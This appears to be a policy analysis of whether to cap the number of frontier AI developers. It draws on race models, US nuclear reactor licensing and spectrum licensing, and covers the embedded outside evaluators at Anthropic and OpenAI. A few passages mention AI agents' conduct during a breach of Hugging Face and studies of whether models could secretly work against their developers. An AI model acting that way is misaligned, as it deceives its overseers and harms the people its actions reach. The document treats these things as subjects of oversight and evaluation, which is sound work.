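Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and progress, according to an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work. This is the most direct support for a cap in any of these models. The authors also see value in binding commitments to slow down and in a public AI project that puts safety first. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies could have a reason to ask for regulation other than shutting out newcomers, since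 common limits would relieve each company of the pressure to cut safety to keep up.

### The price of one more month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares developers racing each other with developers following a common rule on speed. His model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a single share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers.

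The danger in the model is misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The hazard, or rate of catastrophe, rises with the capability of the models and with the speed of progress. Safety research builds up knowledge, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Delay therefore reduces risk by letting developers reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also adds risk because they spend longer at that level.

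The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Gan calls the reduction in H from one more month of delay the "value of a month".

A developer that arrives a month earlier collects its returns sooner, which is worth 0.25% a month in the model, and is more likely to win a commercial prize. A year's head start over two rivals tied with each other raises its chance of winning the prize from a third to 55%. When three developers move at the same pace, the two gains together are worth 2.75% a month to each.

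Suppose that another month of delay by all three developers would lower H by 0.03, or 3%. A developer that waits alone lowers H by only a third of that, or 1%, and gives up 2.75%. It refuses to wait, partly because it ignores how its caution benefits its rivals. If all three wait together, H falls by the full 3% and none of them loses ground to the others, so each gives up only 0.25%. All three would therefore accept a rule requiring the delay, though none would wait without one.

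A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the month's value is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the discount rate, κ is the sensitivity of the prize to a head start, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, this minimum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule the minimum is r alone, so racing developers require 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

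Gan's main results follow from these hurdles.

| Scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
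| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. Takeoff still ends after 69 months because computing power in the model doubles every six months and is about 2,900 times larger by then. Few legislatures would order anything so strict, so the version that allows at most a year's delay is probably a better guide to what a real law could do.

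Requiring more safety research reduces risk much less than limiting the speed of development. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing on safety, racing developers would respond by raising capability research to 75%, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord, which covers audits and controls, will not slow the race.

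Restraint by one company also achieves little. If one of the three cut its research to 0.06%, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule brings.

In the baseline, the prize explains on average 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, and the ignored hazard explains the rest. The prize's share depends on which of the two is removed first. Removing the prize's dependence on speed first closes 91% of the gap. If developers first took full account of the danger their own research created, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%, and the prize would explain only 39% of the original gap.

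### Adding developers to the race

Gan claims that more developers make each one race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on how many developers there are. Each of three developers then contributes a third of that total, and each of five contributes a fifth. When another developer joins, each one's speed adds less to the total, and each has one more rival to take the prize from. The hurdle rises from 5.0% for two developers to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

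Taken literally, the condition means that a new entrant makes every existing developer less dangerous. Gan adopts it to isolate the effect on incentives, but he also works out the case in which each developer's hazard stays the same regardless of how many others there are. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two developers, about 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Developers race hardest when there are three of them, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value as more companies join.

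The total chance of catastrophe still rises with each developer added, from one to five, because each one brings its own risk. Gan presents this as a numerical result for his inputs, and other inputs could reverse it. He and Polborn agree that having more developers can make each one more careful. They disagree about whether the danger adds up across developers, as it plainly does for theft and accidents.

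Each developer in Gan's model keeps the same computing power as the number of developers changes. If a government instead merged three developers and pooled their computing power, the combined project would be faster than any of the originals. It could use the extra power for safety research, as advocates of a single project hope, but nothing in the model guarantees that it would.

### Publishing everything at once

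In Gan's model, open publication slows the race, which complicates the safety case for having few developers. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier, so nobody can get ahead and speed no longer wins the prize. Each developer's research also advances everyone's frontier, so the discounting gain and the added hazard reach the whole industry in the same proportion. Each developer then faces the same trade-off as the industry as a whole, and they all slow to the pace of the common rule.

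Gan lists ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start for the length of the delay. If it keeps some research private, it again has a reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

The result is weaker support for open-weight models than it may seem. Releasing weights discloses far less than publishing every finding, and Meta's practice of releasing a small model while keeping its best one closed does not remove the competition. The theoretical model also leaves out terrorists and criminals, because the only danger it considers is loss of control. Less hurried development would not reassure someone who fears that a published AI model will help build a biological weapon. The theoretical model also assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. If publishing everything made AI much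 less profitable, companies might invest less and slow down further, but they would also have a strong reason not to publish.

### Where the numbers come from

These percentages are not estimates of the real chance of a catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offered them as judgments. He then assumed that racing developers use half of their computing power for capability research, and set κ to produce that behavior. The race in the first row of the table is therefore an assumption, and the model's result is how the other rows compare with it.

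The comparison depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the ignored hazard explains slightly more of the gap than the prize does. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce a race at 50% research with any value of κ, because discounting and the ignored hazard already push developers beyond that pace. Gan replies that the survey figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so his figure should be higher.

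The result also depends on safety research making progress during the delay. If the research produced no useful knowledge, each extra month would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and developers would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule. Someone who doubts that more research time would solve alignment has little reason to accept the 69-month figure, though a delay might still give governments time to prepare.

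### Slowing down without a law

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. In its model, a safety threshold represents the state of alignment research or public preparedness. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

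A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, both firms do better by racing, and no promise to hold back can last. If a firm's rival will race regardless, holding back would reduce the firm's profit growth by (1 − g)α, with no offsetting gain from the rival slowing down, so the firm holds back only if the hazard is even higher.

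Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race. If it is above 1, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing at every stage is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If safety research moves faster, at g = 0.9, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms can agree to hold back at much lower hazards.

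In that middle range, a law could do some good simply by changing what firms expect of each other. Two firms on the threshold would both prefer to hold back, and each races only because it expects the other to race. The firms in this model lose only profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the wider harm would find it easier to hold back.

Secrecy makes it harder for firms to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can develop a model internally for some time before rivals see it. The longer this lag, the more a firm gains from building a secret lead. At intermediate levels of hazard, the agreement holds only if the lag is short enough.

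This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. But their teams choose a safety level once and cannot react, so a team that learns of a close rival can only take more risk. Firms that adjust their speed continuously can punish a rival that breaks an agreement, provided they notice. Frontier developers release AI models every few months and watch one another closely, so continuous adjustment describes them better than a single choice. This supports giving outside evaluators access to AI models that developers use only internally, as the FRONTIER Act would, although the firms would also have to learn of a breach in time to respond.

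*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. A catastrophe would hit every competitor alike, so the risk appears in all of their payoffs and cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy. It therefore does not deter them, however large it is. The disagreement is over whether holding back prevents a catastrophe. It does not if a rival is about to deploy anyway, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader can keep the world safe by waiting, because its rival also stops after catching up.

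### A cap or a common rule

In Gan's model, a single developer's hurdle falls to the discount rate, as it does under a common rule, so a monopoly would move as slowly as the rule requires. Polborn also finds a single developer safest. These results support what advocates of a single project say about the danger of racing, but they leave out the harm a monopoly would do to everyone else. None of the models includes the concentration of power that worries Forethought, or the harm that one flaw in a dominant AI model could do.

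The case for a cap of four or five is much weaker. In Gan's baseline, five developers race as fast as four because research is already at its 95% maximum in both cases. A cap of three lowers the chance of catastrophe from 81% to 75%, and only a cap of two makes a large difference, lowering it to 53%. In Polborn's model, however, two is the worst number to choose. A legislator who wanted to reduce racing only by limiting the number of developers would have to decide which model is right before choosing between two developers and ten.

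A rule that applies to every developer can reduce risk as much as a strict cap on their number without being extreme. If all three developers had to limit capability research to 10% of their computing, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would be 52%, about the same as with two developers racing. With a 5% limit, it would be 40%. All three companies would still be competing under either limit.

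Independent risks still add up under a common rule. If each developer carries its own fixed hazard and ten developers follow the rule that Gan calculated for three, their combined hazard is more than three times as large, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 6% to about 18%. A regulator could respond by tightening the rule or limiting the number of developers, so a cap could still be a useful addition to a common rule, though on this evidence it would be a poor replacement for one.

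Both measures are less effective if a serious rival operates outside the law's jurisdiction. The common rule is also hard to enforce, because every developer bound by it would gain by secretly speeding up. Inspectors would have to see how each company uses its computing power, including any used for work that never leads to a public model. Otherwise the rule would work like a voluntary pledge, and the likely result would be closer to Gan's scenario of one restrained developer and two that keep racing.

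## How closely a small field can be supervised, judged by nuclear reactor licensing

A limit on the number or pace of AI developers depends on inspectors who would notice a violation. Advocates of a small field expect an agency to know five companies better than fifty. Nuclear power offers a long record for testing that expectation. The United States has licensed civilian reactors since the 1950s and now stations federal inspectors at every plant. Congress never capped the number of reactors, but the government approved no new ones for construction between 1978 and 2012.

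### How the United States licenses a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors with a government license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has run the licensing system since 1975, traditionally decides in two steps. A construction permit lets a company build a plant but not operate it. The company later submits a final safety report describing the plant as built, and the NRC grants an operating license only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant will run safely. In March 2026, TerraPower received a construction permit for a reactor in Wyoming. According to POWER's *A Historic First*, the company expects to finish building in 2031, and the commission stressed that the permit did not approve the design.

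When construction and operation are licensed separately, a company can spend billions of dollars on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. In 1989 the NRC therefore added a combined license that covers both. It also introduced design certification, which settles the safety questions about a reactor design once, so that later applicants can rely on the result. The NRC has certified seven designs, of which American utilities have built only Westinghouse's AP1000. Certification would be hard to copy for AI, because a model's design does not determine what it will be able to do.

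Licensees pay for most of their own supervision. Fees cover $929 million of the NRC's budget of about $1 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). Applicants pay for reviewers' time by the hour, at roughly $300 in recent years, and owners pay about $5 million a year for each operating reactor, whether or not they apply for anything.

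The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The company must give them office space and let them go anywhere on the site. They watch the control room, check pumps and valves, and read the plant's records of faults. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine engineering, security and emergency plans. When inspectors find a violation, the NRC can fine the company, order changes or shut the reactor down.

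### Staff per reactor

The NRC oversees 95 separately licensed reactors, according to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. It had 2,477 employees in June 2026, or 26 per reactor, according to a count by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). Some of those employees work on fuel factories, waste or radioactive materials in hospitals. Reactor safety takes about 78% of the NRC's program spending, excluding overhead and university grants, so a fairer figure is about 20 employees per reactor.

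Few of those 20 work at the plant. The reactors share about 55 sites, and two resident inspectors at each would total roughly 110 people. The routine program requires 2,012 hours of direct inspection a year at a typical site with two reactors, about one person's full-time working year, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Most of the other staff review license changes, analyze faults and write rules. An AI regulator would need similar support staff before its inspectors could interpret what they saw.

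In that February 2026 paper, NRC staff proposed cutting direct inspection by 38%, to about 1,250 hours at the typical site. They argued that plants had become safer. The yearly number of events that could have led to a severe accident had fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. Under the revised program, the NRC keeps both resident inspectors but makes regional inspections smaller and less frequent. An NRC employee told CNN that federal inspectors had caught significant problems the plants had missed (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). The improved record doesn't settle whether plants need less inspection, because inspections may have helped produce it.

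The NRC also struggles to fill its resident inspector posts. Seven resident offices fell below 90% of their intended staffing in 2025, according to the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The agency limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant so that inspectors do not grow too close to the people they inspect. In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit from seven years to ten because they could not find enough replacements, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). If an agency with a billion-dollar budget has to give up some independence to fill its posts, a new AI regulator that must compete with developers' salaries would probably have to do the same.

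### What supervision cost in entry

Licensing was only one reason the United States stopped approving reactors. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates made long projects more expensive. Utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, many before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. But the rules also became stricter and less predictable. After the accident, the NRC paused licensing and ordered changes to plants already under construction, so owners paid interest on billions of dollars while contractors redid finished work.

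A second wave of reactor projects failed in the late 2000s. The NRC expected at least 20 applications for 29 reactors and expanded to about 4,000 employees by 2010, or 38 for each of the 104 reactors then operating. It still took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and most of the other applicants gave up, according to Freedom Bunker. Cheap natural gas and weak demand after the 2008 recession explain much of the failure. Hiring more reviewers did not lead to more reactors, because few companies could afford to build the ones the NRC approved.

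A newcomer to the reactor business can face large costs before it sells anything. NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, has said that preparing its application for design certification took more than $500 million and over 2 million hours of work. It applied at the end of 2016, the NRC finished its technical review in 2020, and the certification became final in 2023. That November, NuScale and its first customers, a group of utilities in western states, canceled their project after its expected cost rose sharply. Much of the $500 million went to engineering that any careful company would have to do, so the figure overstates the cost of the license itself. At 2024 rates of spending on research computing, $500 million would last OpenAI about five weeks and a smaller AI developer, MiniMax, three and a half years.

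Researchers have tried to separate regulation from the other causes of rising construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down American costs by component. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation also affects soft costs, however, because rule changes during construction lead to more supervision and redesign.

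Comparisons between countries also suggest that licensing need not make reactors unaffordable. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. South Korea built similar designs repeatedly under one national utility, which kept the rules and the builders more stable. Licensing therefore seems most likely to limit the number of companies in practice when the standards keep changing while applicants are spending money. This is a serious concern for AI, where there are no agreed standards yet.

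### Faster reviews since 2024

Congress and the White House have since tried to make licensing faster and less expensive without abolishing it. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors and gave the NRC new powers to hire and reward staff. It also required the agency to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for license renewals. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) explains that limits on the fees the agency can collect enforce the deadlines, so a slow review now costs the NRC money.

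The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. TerraPower received its permit in March, after a technical review that took nine months less than the agency had first estimated. In September the NRC (2026) approved the Tennessee Valley Authority's small reactor at Clinch River after 14 months. In November it approved four small reactors at Long Mott, a Texas site owned by the chemical company Dow, on an 18-month schedule. The environmental review for Long Mott took less than a year, while earlier ones took three to six years, according to POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*.

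These reviews are shorter than Vogtle's partly because they cover only construction. Vogtle's license also covered operation, for which the three new projects must still apply. Approval does not guarantee construction. Dow will consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and its reactors would start early in the next decade if it goes ahead, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

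The NRC sped up its reviews while losing about a sixth of its staff. About 740 people left between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through retirement or resignation, and the agency hired 270. GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the agency had used only one of the ADVANCE Act's three staffing powers, to pay $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. Most of the people GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays, but GAO thought it was too soon to judge whether streamlining had made up for the losses. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. None of the newly approved reactors has operated, so nobody knows yet whether the faster reviews missed anything.

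The wording of an AI licensing statute would only partly determine how hard it is to enter the field. In reactor licensing, the two-step procedure stayed the same while fees, deadlines and presidential orders changed how long it took. An administration could similarly slow AI reviews to limit the number of developers or rush them to allow more.

### Regulators that served the industry

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1972 and 1973, long public hearings revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to the NRC, and gave research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. New Atlas' *US approves first next-gen nuclear reactor in a decade* describes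 the NRC's mandate as focused mainly on safety.

Separating the two jobs did not ensure close supervision. The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that the new agency had paid too much attention to issuing licenses and too little to the safety of plants already running.

When the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down in March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. An investigation commissioned by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). It found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. The regulator did not make TEPCO fix the problem. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired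 the NRC from 2012 to 2014, told CNN that the "self-inspections" before the accident had overlooked safety problems.

A small field did not make supervision strict in Japan, where only ten companies operated power reactors and TEPCO ran 17 of the country's 54. Officials knew the companies well, but that familiarity made them more willing to accept the companies' assurances. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence of regulatory capture is much stronger here than in most cases, because investigators documented what the public needed, what the regulator did instead and how TEPCO lobbied for it.

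Some observers fear that the United States is again mixing the promotion of nuclear power with its regulation. In September 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor rules under the executive order, which directs it to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. In October it finished a rule that lets applicants reuse safety data from demonstration projects run by the departments of energy and defense. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics objected that this could bypass independent civilian review. The NRC replied that it would still evaluate every application itself, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports. But the NRC now relies more on evidence from the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's work of promoting nuclear power after Congress separated that work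 from regulation in 1974.

An AI licensing agency could have the same conflict. Governments buy AI systems for their armed forces, collect taxes from the industry and want their own companies to lead in AI. An agency inside a commerce ministry would work alongside officials whose job is to help the companies grow, as Japan's nuclear regulator did.

### Who examines AI developers now

Government testing of AI is much smaller than reactor regulation. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, about 1% of the NRC's present budget. A hundred staff divided among five frontier developers would be 20 per developer, the same as the NRC's figure per reactor. But the British staff also do research, and neither institute has a legal right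 to enter a developer's offices, so both examine models that the companies choose to share.

In October Anthropic began to carry out Amodei's September pledge to embed evaluators with access like an employee's, starting with six people from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have offices, company computers and access to internal systems, roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

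| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government | The company | The company |
| Number | At least two per plant, plus regional teams | Six | Six, for four months |
| What they can see | The whole site and its records | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
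| What they can publish | The NRC publishes inspection reports, except sensitive security details | Findings without a company veto, subject to narrow redactions | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Power to stop work | Through the NRC | None | None |

The publication terms are better than critics expected. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can complain publicly without revealing what the company removed. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organizations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

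Anthropic compares its six independent evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank cannot choose its examiners or end their visit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents.

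The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. Anthropic requires them to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Yet it named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. At OpenAI, employees may hesitate to speak to outsiders. The company dismissed three people in October for what it called mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

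Outside reviewers had less access after the July breach of Hugging Face. METR and the research group Redwood Research studied the behavior of OpenAI's agents and could say a lot about what the agents had done. But they arrived after the attack, so they could not have noticed it while it was happening. They also depended on OpenAI for the evidence and had no right to search the company's other projects for similar behavior. METR's proposal for investigating incidents includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behavior, all of which an evaluator who already works in the building can do sooner.

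Evaluators would still lack reliable tests even with better access. Nuclear inspectors compare a valve or pump with a written standard, while AI evaluators give a model questions or tasks and try to infer how it will behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to show that the results mean much outside the test setting. Hiring more evaluators will help less than the nuclear comparison suggests until they have better methods.

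### Five hundred inspectors

If a government hired 500 AI inspectors and divided them equally among its licensees, each would have about 167 inspectors with three licensees, 50 with ten, and about 17 with 30. Fifty inspectors per licensee would be more than twice the NRC's staff per reactor.

The value of that difference depends on what the inspectors can find. Suppose each licensee has a 10% chance per year of developing a serious hidden problem, such as a security flaw, and each inspector assigned to the company has an independent 2% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of n inspectors finds the problem is then 1 − 0.98^n. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of the problems lie where inspectors may not look, such as in a model's architecture. The costs use the NRC's average of about $408,000 a year per full-time employee, including overhead.

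| Licensees | Inspectors each | Yearly cost per licensee | Chance of finding a given problem | Problems missed per year, with full access | Problems missed per year, with a fifth out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 167 | $68 million | 97% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 50 | $20 million | 64% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 17 | $7 million | 29% | 2.1 | 2.3 |

On these invented figures, the small field is far safer, partly because it has fewer problems to find and partly because inspectors find a larger share of them. Restricting inspectors' access makes little difference with 30 licensees, because the inspectors were already missing most problems, but with three licensees it increases the number of missed problems more than sixfold. A government that limits the number of developers to supervise them closely would therefore lose much of the benefit if it let them keep parts of their work off limits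 to inspectors.

The example favors a small field in ways that real inspections would not. Inspectors who work side by side read the same documents and make similar mistakes, so the 167th adds less than the formula implies. Each inspector with access to a developer's systems is also another person a thief could bribe. The number of inspectors need not stay at 500, either. If licensees paid fees as reactor owners do, 30 companies could each fund 50 inspectors for $20 million, the same amount each would pay if there were only ten. The government would then have to find 1,500 qualified people, which is probably harder than raising the $610 million to pay them.

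A small field also makes it easier for regulators to examine safety cases, in which developers argue that their models are safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares these with rules that specify which tests or safeguards developers must use. It lists a small number of developers among the conditions that favor safety cases, because few companies bear the cost and the regulator can review each case promptly and thoroughly. In other industries, including nuclear power, a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a license.

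Suppose 100 of the 500 inspectors review safety cases in teams of 25, and each case takes a team three months. The four teams could review 16 cases a year. Three developers with two new models a year would submit six cases, ten developers would submit 20, and 30 would submit 60. With ten developers the regulator would fall four cases further behind each year, and with 30 it would have to skim most cases or leave developers waiting.

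*Safety cases for frontier AI* does not propose limiting the number of developers. It considers the number likely to be small anyway because frontier AI is so expensive, and doubts only whether that will last. It also warns that safety cases require subjective judgment, which may leave more room for undue favors, and that regulators may rely on the industry for information instead of building their own expertise. Outsiders can check compliance with rules more easily, so safety cases, the method best suited to a small field, also give a regulator like Japan's the most freedom to be lenient.

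### Fewer companies to compare

Regulators learn what one company could do by watching the others. Andrei Shleifer formalized this idea in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). He considered local monopolies, such as water suppliers, whose regulator cannot see how cheaply they could operate. If a company can charge whatever it spends, it has no reason to economize. Shleifer's solution is to set each company's price by the average cost of similar companies elsewhere.

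Suppose three identical companies each spend $10 per unit, and the regulator pays each the average cost of the other two. If one cuts its cost to $8, it still receives $10 and keeps the $2 difference. The other two now receive $9, the average of $8 and $10, so they must cut costs too. No company can raise its own price by exaggerating its costs. The method fails if the companies agree to keep their costs high. It also requires that the companies be similar or that the regulator can measure their differences.

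A safety regulator could use the same comparison without setting prices. If a developer tells inspectors that it would need two years to vet everyone who can copy its model weights, but nine others have done it in six months, the inspectors have good reason not to believe the claim. If nine developers each report 30 to 50 security incidents a year and the tenth reports four, the tenth is probably failing to notice or report some. With only two developers, the inspectors could not tell which one's numbers were unusual, and with one they would have nothing to compare.

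The NRC depends on such comparisons. Its finding that dangerous events fell by 60% is based on about 2,500 years of reactor operation, from around 100 reactors over 25 years. Three AI developers would take more than 800 years to build up as much experience. A regulator could count training runs instead, but there would be only a few a year, and each generation of models would differ from the last. It could also exchange data with foreign regulators or run its own laboratory to check what companies claim. These would help, but none would replace comparing a dozen domestic companies that do the same task in different ways.

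### Licensees too few to shut down

A regulator's threat to close a company works only if the public can do without the company for a while. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years, and its owners used power from other sources. An average American reactor supplies about 0.2% of the country's electricity, so the NRC can close one without causing a shortage.

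Japan's regulator had more difficulty supervising the utility TEPCO. In 2002 the company admitted that it had falsified inspection records, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut down for checks. The government feared blackouts in Tokyo that summer, and the first reactors restarted within weeks. TEPCO kept its licenses and was still running Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami hit in 2011.

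If three licensed developers served equal shares of the market, closing one would cut off a third of the customers, and the other two might not have enough chips to serve them. Governments already hesitate to restrain the industry. CNBC reports that Trump signaled in September he would let the companies police themselves, because he did not want to impede an industry that drives the economy and the stock market. With fewer developers, the economy would depend more on each one.

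Fees would make this worse, because the three licensees in the example would each pay a third of the regulator's $204 million budget. Revoking one license would therefore cost the agency a third of its income, whereas the NRC loses only about 1% of its reactor fees when one reactor closes. Congress could avoid the problem by funding an AI regulator from general taxes, but the agency would then depend on yearly appropriations, which the companies could lobby to cut.

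The regulator would also need the companies' cooperation to understand what they do. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends overseeing frontier developers closely and calls a collaborative relationship between them and the regulator vital, because the developers have most of the expertise. If there were only three developers, each could bargain with that expertise, for example by offering better access in return for a lighter penalty, whereas a regulator overseeing ten could learn the same things from another company.

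Milder penalties would reduce the problem. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would let a regulator stop a single training run instead of closing a company. The developer would lose money and time, but its customers would keep the models they already use. The threat would be credible even with three licensees, as long as the danger came from a model still in training. A regulator with few licensees would be most likely to hesitate over suspending a model that millions of people already use, because that would disrupt their work.

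## What happened when regulators fixed the number of spectrum licenses

Mobile phone licensing can show what a numerical cap does to a market, which nuclear licensing cannot, because the United States never set a maximum number of reactors. From the early 1980s until the mid-1990s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed two cellular companies in each local market, and economists have studied what callers paid. American and British regulators later tried several ways of letting new companies enter.

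### Why governments license the airwaves

When two nearby radio stations broadcast on the same frequency, they interfere with each other and listeners hear neither properly. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) traces how the United States dealt with this interference. A 1912 law, prompted by concern for safety at sea, required radio stations to hold a federal license. When broadcasting spread in the 1920s, the Navy wanted a government monopoly under its own control. Congress instead created a commission in 1927 to grant licenses according to the public interest, and the FCC took over the job in 1934. Until 1981, officials chose between competing applicants by holding hearings on their merits. They also dictated each winner's service, technology and business model.

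The economist Ronald Coase attacked this system in a 1959 article. He agreed that the law had to prevent interference, but he denied that scarcity was a reason for officials to choose the users. Land is scarce too, and there would be chaos if one person could plant a crop on a plot, a second could build a house there and a third could replace the house with a parking lot. Governments prevent this by defining who owns the land and letting owners sell it, and Coase thought they could do the same with frequencies. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, count the article among the most important on the subject because it also contained the first version of his famous theorem about property rights.

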